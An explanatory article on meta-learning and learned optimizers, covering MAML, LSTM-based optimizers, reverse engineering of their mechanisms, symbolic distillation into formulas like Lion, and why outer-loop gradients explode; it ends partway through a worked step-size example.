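# Meta-learning and learned optimizers: how systems learn to learn, and what learning algorithms they end up with

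## Two loops of learning

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning that trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Ordinary training uses one data set to teach one skill. A classifier's success at separating cats from dogs doesn't show whether it could separate cats from horses. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) extends this example to many species with only ten pictures of each. That is too little data to train a standard classifier properly, but every new pair of species poses the same kind of problem, and a system can get better at solving it.

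Two processes run at different speeds. The **inner loop** is the fast learning that happens within one task. The **outer loop** is the slow training, across many tasks, that shapes how the inner loop learns. The tasks come from a **task distribution** $p(T)$, a collection of tasks together with their probabilities. The outer loop adjusts a set of numbers $\varphi$, the **meta-parameters**, and what it minimises is the **meta-loss**. If $\theta'_T(\varphi)$ stands for whatever the inner loop produces on task $T$, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ for the error on that task, the outer loop looks for

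$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\big[\mathcal{L}_T(\theta'_T(\varphi))\big].$$

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) gives the objective in nearly this form, with the expectation over tasks as the outer level and the expression inside it as the inner level. The error in the brackets is usually measured on examples that the inner loop did not learn from, so each task's test error is the outer loop's training signal. Running the outer loop is called meta-training, and the **inner learner** is whatever learns within a task after meta-training.

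### The machinery

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights $\theta$. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the network does, and the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill, again and again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back through the layers. The chain rule works on any sequence of differentiable operations, including a run of gradient descent, so the outer loop can often differentiate through the inner loop and use gradient descent on $\varphi$ as well.

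A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of activations, from each step to the next: $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. Backpropagation through time trains the network by treating the steps as layers of a very deep network and applying the chain rule backward through them. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain that the error signal tends to grow or shrink exponentially as it travels back, so the network either trains erratically or fails to connect an event with its distant consequences. To address this, they introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cells can connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

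Some tasks require the learner to act rather than predict. Reinforcement learning models them as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each move. The learner looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward. Hoppmann and Scholz use a racing game as an example and vary how slippery the track is to create a distribution of tasks. The simplest case is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has several arms with unknown average payouts and no changing state. The player must divide a limited number of pulls between finding out which arm is good and pulling the arm that looks best.

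### What the outer loop can learn

Perhaps the least intrusive choice is to learn only the initial weights and leave the inner loop as plain gradient descent. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced this method, known as MAML. From shared starting weights $\theta$, the inner loop takes one or a few steps on each sampled task, $\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$. The outer loop then changes $\theta$ to reduce the summed loss $\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta'_i)$, measured at the adapted weights. The exact outer gradient contains second derivatives because it is taken through the inner gradient step. When the network had to distinguish five unfamiliar image classes after one example of each, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy, against 28.9% for a fine-tuning baseline. Dropping the second derivatives lowered accuracy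 only slightly, to 48.1%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from measuring the loss after the inner step.

The outer loop can instead learn the update rule itself. A function with its own parameters $\varphi$ replaces $-\alpha\nabla L$ and turns gradients into weight changes. Once trained, this function is called a learned optimizer. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used a small recurrent network as the function in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*.

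The remaining option, memory-based meta-learning, leaves the weights fixed in the inner loop. The outer loop trains a recurrent network's weights over many tasks, and within each task the network adapts only through its hidden state, as in RL², a reinforcement learning agent from 2016. The trained weights encode a learning procedure, which stores what it learns about the current task in the network's activations.

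Experimenters can test for memory-based learning by freezing the weights and checking whether performance still improves within a task. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) set up their evaluation this way in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, with fixed weights and activations that kept changing as input arrived. The experimenter resets the hidden state, presents a new task and plots the error against the number of examples so far. If the error falls, the network is learning through changes in its hidden state. An error that is low from the first example instead indicates a fixed skill that already covers the task. A network trained with MAML cannot pass this test, because it adapts only by changing its weights.

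### A worked example

Take tasks of the form $f(x) = a x^2/2$, where $a$ is 1 or 4 with equal probability. The inner loop starts at $x=1$ and makes one gradient step. The only meta-parameter is the step size $s$.

The gradient is $ax$, so the step leads from 1 to $1 - sa$, where the loss is $a(1-sa)^2/2$. Averaged over tasks, the meta-loss is

$$M(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[a] - 2s\,\mathbb{E}[a^2] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^3]\big),$$

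and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$s^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^3]} = \frac{8.5}{32.5} \approx 0.26.$$

One step of that size cuts the mean loss from 1.25 to about 0.14. The loss on the steep task ($a=4$) drops from 2 to about 0.004, while the loss on the shallow task drops only from 0.5 to about 0.27. The best step size would be 1 for the shallow task alone and 0.25 for the steep task alone. The compromise is close to the steep task's value because a poorly sized step adds much more to the loss on steep tasks.

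On an unseen task with $a = 10$, the same step size multiplies $x$ by $1 - 2.6 = -1.6$ at each step. The point jumps over the minimum and lands further away than it started, and the loss grows by a factor of about 2.6 per step. Gradient descent with this step size diverges for every $a$ above roughly 7.6. The step size is the best possible one for its task distribution, but it diverges on these tasks outside it. Meta-generalization is how well a learned procedure works on tasks unlike those of its meta-training, and the meta-loss contains no term for it.

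A more flexible rule can exploit an accident of how the tasks were set up. Every task here starts at $x=1$ and has its minimum at $x=0$, so the rule "subtract 1, whatever the gradient" brings the meta-loss to exactly zero, lower than any step size achieves. It even solves $a=10$. But the rule isn't really an optimizer. If it starts from $x=0.5$, it steps to $-0.5$, then to $-1.5$, and keeps moving away from the minimum. A low meta-loss alone is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm the outer loop has found.

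### Tuning, multi-task training and fine-tuning

Choosing a step size resembles hyperparameter tuning, the routine search for good settings before a training run. Huisman and colleagues note that the broadest sense of "meta-learning" includes hyperparameter optimisation, and Finn and colleagues allow the step size in MAML to be either fixed or meta-learned. Someone who tunes for a single task gets 1 or 0.25 in the example above and starts again when the task changes. Meta-learning instead chooses once for a whole distribution of tasks, and the choice is judged on tasks that weren't used to make it. Most meta-learning systems also learn far more than a few settings, up to every weight in a network.

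Multi-task training fits one model to a fixed list of tasks by minimising the sum of their losses. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that it has no outer level and no evaluation on unseen tasks. The model is therefore evaluated only on how well it performs the listed tasks, not on how quickly it would learn a new one.

Fine-tuning, the method most similar to MAML, takes a network pretrained on plentiful data and trains it for a few more gradient steps on the task of interest. MAML ends with the same few steps, but its earlier training lowers the loss the network will have after them, whereas pretraining lowers the network's current loss.

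Finn and colleagues compared MAML with pretraining on sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own amplitude and phase, and the network had to reproduce it from a few points. Pretraining on all the waves at once gave the network contradictory targets for the same input, and it overfitted badly when fine-tuned on five points. The MAML network recovered the curve from five points, even when they all lay in one half of the input range, so its starting weights must have encoded something about the periodic shape. It also kept improving over further gradient steps, although meta-training had optimized only for the result after one. The waves all came from one narrow family, though, and the experiment didn't test other kinds of curve.

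Foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many uses, have made the boundary harder to draw. In Hoppmann and Scholz's scheme, adapting these models resembles testing a meta-learner, but pretraining them does not resemble meta-training, because no outer loop explicitly optimises the result of the adaptation. That seems the right place to draw the line, though a system can get better at learning even if nobody has specified a meta-loss.

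### Origins

The idea predates the hardware that made it practical. In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*, a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Schmidhuber (1987) applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself. One level of evolution improves programs, a second improves how the first evolves them, and so on. He argued that a small number of algorithms cannot capture the essence of learning, and that a learner needs many strategies suited to different contexts. Schmidhuber (2017) later described his own thesis as the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI.

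Two lines of work from 1990 are closer to present methods. Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier proposed learning a synaptic rule, a formula for changing the strength of a connection, and their proposal is an ancestor of the learned optimizer. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe it as a simple parametric rule that avoids backpropagation in the inner loop. The same year, Neil Cotter and Peter Conwell showed that a recurrent network with fixed weights can learn, which is the principle behind memory-based meta-learning.

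*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) shows how a network with fixed weights can learn. The construction starts with a single connection and an ordinary learning algorithm that computes the connection's new weight from its old weight, the input, the output and the error. That algorithm is a function, so a second network can approximate it. The second network has to be recurrent because it must store the old weight, which it does as a signal going round a loop. A unit that multiplies its input by that signal then replaces the original connection. The original weight is now an activation, and all the remaining weights are constant.

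Cotter and Conwell had shown that such networks exist. Earlier attempts to find a good one by search mostly used evolutionary methods, which become infeasible when there are many weights. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) took the view that any recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine, though a very poor one, and that gradient descent on those weights can improve it.

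In their set-up, each training sequence consisted of examples from a single function. At step $j$ the network received the current argument $x(j)$ and the correct answer to the *previous* step, $y(j-1)$, and had to output $y(j)$. It needed the earlier answers to identify the function, but if it had also received the current answer, it could have copied that to the output. The loss counted errors at every step, so the outer loop favoured weights under which the network identified the function quickly.

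Only the LSTM succeeded among the architectures they compared on simple Boolean functions. A larger LSTM, with 5,373 weights, learned quadratic functions of two variables, and after meta-training it needed about 35 examples to approximate a new one. Meta-training took 25,000 passes over sequences from 128 functions. On another family of functions, the network needed about 10 examples to learn when the meta-training sequences were 64 examples long, and about 50 when they were 1,000 long. The first few mistakes in a long sequence count for less in the meta-loss, so the outer loop produced a slower but more exact learner.

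Younger and colleagues also examined the trained networks' internals as far as they could. The network trained on Boolean functions of two arguments represented each of the 16 possible functions as a four-bit code in its memory cells. It passes the frozen-weights test, but it seems more like it is identifying which of the 16 functions applies, all of which were available in training, than learning a function from scratch. The quadratic learner held continuous values. It also produced a signal, which nobody had programmed, that shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples so far. The researchers believed this gave early errors more influence, much as an engineer might lower a step size over a training run.

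## An optimizer that is itself a neural network

People train most neural networks with one of a few hand-designed extensions of gradient descent. Momentum keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, $v \leftarrow \beta v + \nabla L(\theta)$, and steps along $-v$, so the weights move faster where successive gradients agree and barely move where they keep reversing. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Adam does both. Only the step size and a couple of other settings in these rules are adapted to the problem. Andrychowicz and colleagues wanted a rule specialised to one class of problems, so they trained it on examples from that class instead of analysing the class mathematically.

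### One small network for every weight

Their update has the form of gradient descent, with a network's output as the step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+g_t,\qquad (g_t,\,h_{t+1})=m(\nabla f(\theta_t),\,h_t;\,\varphi).$$

Here $f$ is the loss of the network being trained, $m$ is an LSTM with meta-parameters $\varphi$, and $h_t$ is its hidden state. The hidden state lets the LSTM use earlier gradients too, as momentum does.

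The outer loop minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, f(\theta_t)\Big]$$

with $w_t=1$ for every step. What one usually wants from an optimizer is a low loss at the end, which would mean counting only $f(\theta_T)$. But then only the final step would give the outer loop any direct signal, and it could learn nothing from part of a run. Summing over the trajectory solves both problems at a price: a rule that cuts the loss fast and then stalls can beat one that starts slowly and ends lower.

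To improve $\varphi$, the outer loop differentiates this sum. Changing $\varphi$ affects later losses in two ways. It changes $g_t$, which moves the weights directly, and it thereby changes the gradient at the new position, which is the LSTM's next input. Tracing the second effect requires second derivatives of $f$. Andrychowicz and colleagues left it out by assuming $\partial\nabla f(\theta_t)/\partial\varphi=0$, which treats the incoming gradients as fixed even though they depend on the LSTM's earlier steps. Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, attributed the omission to limitations of the Torch software library and computed the full gradient in their own system.

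Andrychowicz and colleagues ran a separate copy of one small LSTM for each weight. Feeding the whole gradient to a single recurrent network would have been impractical. For 10,000 weights, a recurrent network with one hidden unit per weight would need 100 million connections among its hidden units alone, and it would fit only networks of exactly that size. The LSTM copies share the same meta-parameters, but each has its own hidden state, so two weights with different gradient histories can receive different updates. With two layers of 20 units, the LSTM has roughly 5,000 meta-parameters, however large the target network is. The same trained optimizer can run on a network of another size, and the order of the weights doesn't affect their updates. The design still uses much more memory than Adam, because each copy stores about 80 numbers of state, while Adam stores two per weight.

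Each copy receives only the gradient of its own weight, with no information about the weight's layer or the neighbouring weights. This matters when the loss surface is a narrow valley that runs diagonally across several weights, because the best change to one weight then depends on the others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, records these dependences in its off-diagonal entries, and Newton-type methods use them to step along the valley. A rule that handles each weight separately, as Adam and RMSProp also do, cannot do this. Andrychowicz and colleagues sketched two extensions, though they used neither in their main experiments. One averages some of the LSTM cells across all copies, which lets the optimizer limit the overall length of the gradient. The other adds a shared memory with which the optimizer could in principle reproduce BFGS, a classical method that builds an estimate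 of the inverse Hessian from successive gradients.

A smaller difficulty is that gradients in different layers can differ by orders of magnitude, and small inputs tend to have little effect on a neural network. The researchers therefore split the gradient into two inputs, $\log|\nabla|/10$ and the gradient's sign, and used a linear formula for gradients with magnitude below $e^{-10}$.

### Results on 100-step runs

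The baselines were plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), RMSProp, Adam and Nesterov's variant of momentum, each with default settings except for the step size, which was chosen to give the best final result on each problem. In the first two experiments, runs lasted 100 steps and the outer loop trained on unrolls of 20 steps. On random ten-dimensional quadratics, $f(\theta)=\|W\theta-y\|^2$ with Gaussian entries in $W$ and $y$, the learned optimizer outperformed the baselines by a wide margin on functions not used in meta-training.

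It also won at training a small classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and kept its lead when the run continued to 200 steps. The classifier had one hidden layer of 20 sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. But this task distribution was very narrow, because the architecture and data never changed and runs differed only in their starting weights and in the random batches of 128 images used to compute each gradient. A step size and schedule that suited this one classifier might have been enough to win.

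The transfer tests are therefore more informative. The optimizer still did well when the classifier had 40 hidden units instead of 20, or two hidden layers instead of one. It failed when the researchers replaced the sigmoid units with ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The data and the number of weights were the same as in meta-training, but the gradients behaved differently over a run, and the LSTM receives only the gradient.

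A single shared LSTM was not adequate for training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier combined convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, with fully connected ones, so the researchers trained a separate LSTM for each type of layer. The classifier then learned much faster than it did with the baseline optimizers, and a version of the learned optimizer that had trained only on other image classes did nearly as well.

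The largest jump in size came in neural style transfer, where the optimizer adjusts an image's pixels rather than a network's weights. The goal is an image that combines the content of one picture with the style of another. After meta-training with a single style on images of 12,288 pixel values, the optimizer still worked well on images of 49,152 values in a new style. Quadrupling the number of parameters hurt performance less here than changing the activation function had on MNIST.

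### The update rule as a policy

Li and Malik (2016), in *Learning to Optimize*, reached a similar idea at about the same time through reinforcement learning. They treated a running optimizer as a Markov decision process. The state is the current position together with recent gradients and loss values, the action is the next step, and the cost is the loss at the current position. A policy is then an update rule, and the policy with the lowest total cost is the one that brings the loss down fastest. This total cost is the loss summed over every step, as in the LSTM optimizer.

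Their policy was a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. It had no recurrent memory and instead received the gradients and loss changes of the last 25 steps. They trained it with guided policy search, which repeats two steps. It first improves the trajectories using simple local models of the dynamics and the cost, then trains the network by supervised learning to reproduce them. The first target trajectories came from gradient descent with well-tuned momentum, so the policy began by imitating a good hand-designed rule.

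The problems were tiny. They were two kinds of regression in three dimensions and a 12-weight classifier with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. On the classifier, the learned policy clearly beat gradient descent, momentum, conjugate gradients and L-BFGS, a memory-saving version of BFGS. On a regression with a loss designed to tolerate outliers, momentum was faster than the policy for about the first 30 steps. On logistic regression, whose loss surface is a single bowl, Li and Malik excluded the 6% of problems on which L-BFGS or conjugate gradients diverged or oscillated. On the rest, L-BFGS reached slightly better final values than the policy. The policy also worked well on runs longer than the 40 steps used in training.

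This method doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole run. Because the policy takes the full gradient vector as input, it could in principle exploit interactions between weights. But this input also ties the policy to one problem size and becomes unwieldy with thousands of weights. *Learning to Optimize Neural Nets* (2017) extended the approach to noisy, high-dimensional problems such as training shallow networks. Most later learned optimizers are still trained by unrolling the run and differentiating through it.

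### From recurrent memory to hand-chosen inputs

Wichrowska and colleagues kept the recurrent network but redesigned most of the rest of the optimizer. They first confirmed that the 2016 optimizer, after meta-training on a sigmoid network, failed on ReLU and convolutional networks even with the same digits. Their replacement has three levels. A recurrent network with 10 hidden units runs for each weight, one with 20 units runs for each weight matrix or bias vector, and a single 20-unit network runs for the whole problem. Average states pass upwards and each higher network sends a signal back down, so information about a layer can influence the step for every weight in it. The per-weight networks account for nearly all the optimizer's own overhead, and they are much smaller than the earlier two-layer LSTM.

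They also replaced the raw gradient input with averages of the gradient over several time scales, rescaled by their usual size as in RMSProp and Adam, and comparisons of gradient sizes across those time scales. A short average that differs from a long one indicates that the gradient is noisy or changing quickly. The network's outputs included a direction and a change in the logarithm of the step size. Each training run started from a random step size between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, so the network had to adjust the step size from the gradients rather than memorise one good value. When the researchers removed features like these and repeated meta-training, performance on a small convolutional network dropped.

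Meta-training used only small artificial problems, such as quadratic bowls, noisy logistic regressions and standard two-dimensional test functions. It included no neural networks, but the optimizer still roughly matched tuned versions of Adam, RMSProp and momentum on small fully connected and convolutional networks. On Inception V3 and ResNet V2, large classifiers for the ImageNet photograph collection, it performed comparably for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress. With Inception, the loss settled near 6.5, not far below the 6.9 that uniform guessing among 1,000 classes would give. With small batches, the optimizer was also much slower than Adam in real time.

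Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) removed the recurrence in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. Their optimizer is an ordinary feedforward network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and about 1,000 meta-parameters, and it runs separately for each weight. Its inputs are the gradient, the weight's current value, running averages of the gradient at several time scales, and an encoding of the step number. It outputs a direction $d$ and a logarithmic step size $s$, and the weight changes by $-d\,e^{s}$. The memory is now in the running averages, which people designed, and only the rule for combining them is learned. On the small image classifiers it was trained for, this optimizer reached a lower test loss than tuned Adam, RMSProp and momentum, in less real time.

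*Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) presented a new hierarchical optimizer that took extra inputs, such as validation loss, and used it to train further learned optimizers from scratch. But *Celo2* (2026) still uses a small per-weight network, with normalised outputs to help it handle large-scale tasks.

It is uncertain how much of the progress came from architecture. In *Training Stronger Baselines for Learning to Optimize*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) left the 2016 LSTM unchanged but trained it better. They lengthened the unrolls in stages, from 100 steps to 200, 500 and 1,000, and for part of the training they trained the LSTM to reproduce the updates that Adam and other standard rules would make. It then outperformed newer, more complicated designs on several tasks. Earlier comparisons between architectures may therefore partly have measured how well each one worked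 when poorly trained.

### Inside a trained optimizer

In an early attempt to see what their LSTM had learned, Andrychowicz and colleagues plotted its updates to single pixel values in the style-transfer task. The updates were larger than those of SGD or Adam and showed some kind of momentum, but at some steps they responded to the gradient in the opposite direction from Adam's. The plots did not explain how the LSTM produced these updates.

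The most thorough attempt to find it is probably *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020). The team trained recurrent optimizers, whose only input was the gradient, on four separate tasks: random linear regressions, the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley in two dimensions), a small network that separates two interleaved crescents of points, and a convolutional MNIST classifier with 82,250 weights. Each learned optimizer had a lower average loss over the run than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even when those baselines were tuned with a search over 2,500 settings. However, this average favours early progress, and on linear regression momentum was still lowering the loss late in the run.

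For a single weight $x$ with gradient $g$, such an optimizer consists of two equations:

$$h_{k+1}=F(h_k,g_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+w^{\top}h_{k+1}.$$

The researchers studied the network with two tools. The first is the update function, which they obtained by freezing the state $h$ and plotting the change in $x$ against the gradient. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line. Momentum shifts the line up or down, clipping flattens its ends, and RMSProp changes its slope, which serves as an effective learning rate. The second tool is the fixed point, a state the network would stay in if the gradient held constant.

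**Momentum.** Near a fixed point $h^*$ for zero gradient, a linear approximation describes how the state evolves:

$$h_{k+1}-h^*\approx J\,(h_k-h^*)+b\,g_k.$$

$J$ contains the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state, and $b$ contains those with respect to the gradient. Along the eigenvectors of $J$, the linearized update splits into independent equations of the form $v_j\leftarrow\beta_j v_j+\alpha_j g$. Each is the momentum rule, with an eigenvalue $\beta_j$ as its decay factor. At $\beta_j=0.9$, for example, a past gradient loses half its influence in six or seven steps.

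Any smooth recurrent network behaves this way close enough to a stable fixed point, so the equation alone is weak evidence that the optimizer learned momentum. The trained optimizers' behavior is stronger evidence. They did converge to such points. On the Rosenbrock task, a single eigenvector dominated, and moving the state along it shifted the update function up and down, as accumulated velocity does in momentum. In one linear-regression optimizer, the main eigenvalue and its learning rate matched the best settings for hand-tuned momentum, and running only that component reproduced the whole optimizer almost exactly. With more meta-training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, later used a similar eigenvalue analysis to determine when optimization stays stable, and redesigned a learned optimizer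 accordingly.

**Gradient clipping.** The update functions levelled off at large gradients. The step size was bound to have a limit because the researchers used gated recurrent units, whose hidden state is bounded. Meta-training could adjust where that limit lay relative to the gradients the task produced. On linear regression, most gradients fell on the straight part of the update function's curve. On the Rosenbrock task, more of them reached the flat part, which may let the optimizer move quickly along the valley floor without taking too large a step when it strays onto the steep walls.

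**Learning-rate schedules.** A schedule changes the step size over time regardless of the gradients. These optimizers receive no step counter, so the timing has to come from the hidden state. When the researchers held the gradient at zero, the state drifted from its starting point towards a fixed point. The drift was at right angles to the output weights $w$, so it did not change $x$, but the slope of the update function changed along the way. On linear regression and MNIST, the learning rate first rose and then fell. The other two optimizers had no clear schedule. The shrinking signal that Younger and colleagues noticed in their quadratic learner may have worked in a similar way.

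**Learning-rate adaptation.** The researchers then held the gradient at various non-zero values and found a different fixed point for each. On the first three tasks, these points form an S-shaped curve, with the largest positive and negative gradients at its two ends. Several large gradients in a row pull the state towards one end, where the update function is shallower and the effective learning rate is lower. When the gradients shrink, the state returns to the middle and the rate rises again. RMSProp has a similar effect, but it works by dividing the gradient by the square root of a stored average of squared gradients. Momentum with a fixed learning rate presumably needs a rate low enough for the largest gradient that might occur, and its best rate did match the lowest rates of the learned optimizers.

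The MNIST optimizer adapted differently, using a line of resting states. The position on that line set the learning rate, so different weights could settle at different rates. Biases had much lower rates than other weights, and later layers had higher rates than earlier ones, even though no input identifies the layer. Gradient sizes also differed between these groups, so the optimizer may have used gradient statistics to recover some of the information lost by running a separate copy for each weight. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

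Nearly all the behaviours were already familiar from hand-designed optimizers. Even momentum at several time scales, which the MNIST optimizer appears to use, was already known as aggregated momentum. The novelty was mostly in the mechanisms, especially adaptation through the position of the hidden state. On MNIST, a very large gradient produced a smaller step than a moderately large one. This happened with several random seeds and remains unexplained, and the researchers could not tell whether it helps. They also lacked a complete account of how the separate mechanisms combine.

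### From networks to formulas

A formula would be easier to check than a set of eigenvalue plots. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, obtained formulas by symbolic regression, a search over mathematical expressions for one that is both simple and accurate. They ran a trained LSTM optimizer, recorded its inputs and updates, and used an evolutionary search to find expressions that predict the update from the last 20 gradients. For an LSTM that had learned to train digit classifiers, one result was

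$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)}\Big(\operatorname{erfc}\big(\sinh(\nabla f_t)+\textstyle\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(\nabla f_{t-i})\big)-1\Big).$$

The formula is unusual but has recognisable parts. The first factor is a decaying step size that falls roughly as $t^{-0.835}$. The sum is a momentum term that clips each past gradient with $\tanh$. The function $\operatorname{erfc}(z)-1$ falls smoothly from $+1$ to $-1$, so it limits the size of the step and points it in the direction opposite to the accumulated gradient. Since $t$ was not an input to the LSTM, the decay presumably reflects a drift in its hidden state like the one behind the learned schedules.

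To test how reliable such formulas are, Zheng and colleagues applied the method to known rules. It recovered gradient descent exactly and accounted for 97% of the variation in momentum's updates, but for only 89% in Adam's, and the Adam formula contained spurious terms. For learned optimizers, how much worse the formula performed than the network depended on the design. The 2016 LSTM, with improved training, reached a loss of 0.19 as a network and 0.33 as a formula, although both figures varied widely between runs. A smaller LSTM with Adam-style averages among its inputs reached 0.08 as a network and 0.09 as a formula, and its formula was less than a third as complex. When the inputs already summarize past gradients, the rule left for the network to learn may be simple enough to write down. After further tuning, this formula trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to a score of 95.40, against 95.31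 for the best SGD setting in the comparison, a gap too small to rank them.

Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, looked instead at the paths that the weights follow. Some changes to a network's weights have no effect on its output, such as adding the same constant to every bias of a softmax layer, which turns scores into class probabilities. The loss is flat in that direction, so the bias gradients always add up to zero, and gradient descent never moves that way. But an optimizer can move that way if it applies a nonlinear function, such as clipping, to each coordinate separately. For example, the gradient $(3,-1,-2)$ adds up to zero, but its signs, $(1,-1,-1)$, add up to $-1$. Learned optimizers broke such constraints far more than SGD or Adam did, and large violations nearly always accompanied the fast early drop in loss.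 When the researchers penalised the violations during meta-training, performance suffered badly. Movement along a flat direction can't itself lower the loss, so perhaps the penalty did harm by suppressing the strongly clipped steps that cause this movement.

They found the same pattern in Lion, a rule that researchers discovered in 2023 by searching over short programs. Lion moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction given by the sign of a mixture of the current gradient and momentum. Replacing the smooth $\operatorname{erfc}$ curve in the distilled formula with a hard step and removing the decay gives much the same rule.

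Lion was a readable formula from the start, so nobody had to reverse-engineer it, and other researchers have also searched for readable formulas. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) used evolutionary search and again arrived at sign-based updates, without the correction that Adam applies to its running averages early in training. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for large language models, describes Lion's readability as a strength but raises the question of whether rules found on small proxy tasks carry over to full-scale training. No comparably detailed analysis of a neural optimizer seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *OPTScientist* (2026), which searches for optimizers in a restricted programming language, still describes learned optimizers as often hard to interpret and compute-intensive to train.

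## Why an optimizer is hard to train

Much of the difficulty comes from the outer gradient. To improve a learned optimizer, the outer loop must determine how a small change in the meta-parameters would alter a training run of perhaps thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the one before.

### The outer gradient

Let the state $s_t$ hold the weights of the network in training, together with any memory the optimizer keeps, such as momentum. One inner step is $s_t=u(s_{t-1};\varphi)$, and the meta-loss adds up the losses along the run, $\mathcal{L}(\varphi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(s_t)$. The meta-parameters affect $s_t$ directly, through step $t$, and indirectly, because they also influenced the state from which that step started. The chain rule adds the two effects:

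$$\frac{ds_t}{d\varphi}=J_t\,\frac{ds_{t-1}}{d\varphi}+B_t,\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}},\quad B_t=\frac{\partial u(s_{t-1};\varphi)}{\partial\varphi}.$$

The Jacobian $J_t$ is a matrix of partial derivatives that describes how a small displacement before step $t$ carries over to the state after it. Substituting the equation into itself, back to the start of the run, gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varphi}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ell(s_t)^{\top}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\big(J_tJ_{t-1}\cdots J_{k+1}\big)B_k.$$

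Each term is the effect of the meta-parameters at step $k$ on the loss at step $t$, passed through every step in between. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula of this kind and points out that it applies equally to recurrent networks, physics simulators and learned optimizers.

In their 2018 paper, Metz and colleagues worked out the case where the only meta-parameter is the step size $\alpha$ of gradient descent and only the final loss counts. The Jacobian is then $I-\alpha H$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and

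$$\frac{df(\theta_T)}{d\alpha}=-\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big[\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big]\nabla f(\theta_i).$$

For a single step, this derivative reduces to $-\nabla f(\theta_1)^{\top}\nabla f(\theta_0)$. If the two gradients point the same way, it is negative, and a larger step would have lowered the loss further.

On longer runs, the product of Jacobians dominates the gradient. Along a direction with constant curvature $h$, each intervening step multiplies the influence of an earlier step by $1-\alpha h$. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of that influence, while a factor with absolute value 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber met the same problem in recurrent networks, but they could design the LSTM to have better-behaved Jacobians. The designer of an optimizer has less freedom because the Jacobian contains the Hessian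 of whatever problem a user wants to solve. Very small step sizes would keep the factors close to 1, but they would also make the optimizer slow.

### A cliff beside the best setting

The following example is made up for illustration and doesn't come from a published experiment. Take $f(x,y)=(10x^2+0.1y^2)/2$, start at $(1,1)$ and use one fixed step size $\alpha$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-10\alpha$ and $y$ by $1-0.1\alpha$, so the loss after $T$ steps is

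$$f_T(\alpha)=5\,(1-10\alpha)^{2T}+0.05\,(1-0.1\alpha)^{2T}.$$

| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps | Derivative of the 100-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.0067 | −0.14 |
| 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.0011 | −0.022 |
| 0.21 | 6.1 | 950 million | 1.7 trillion |

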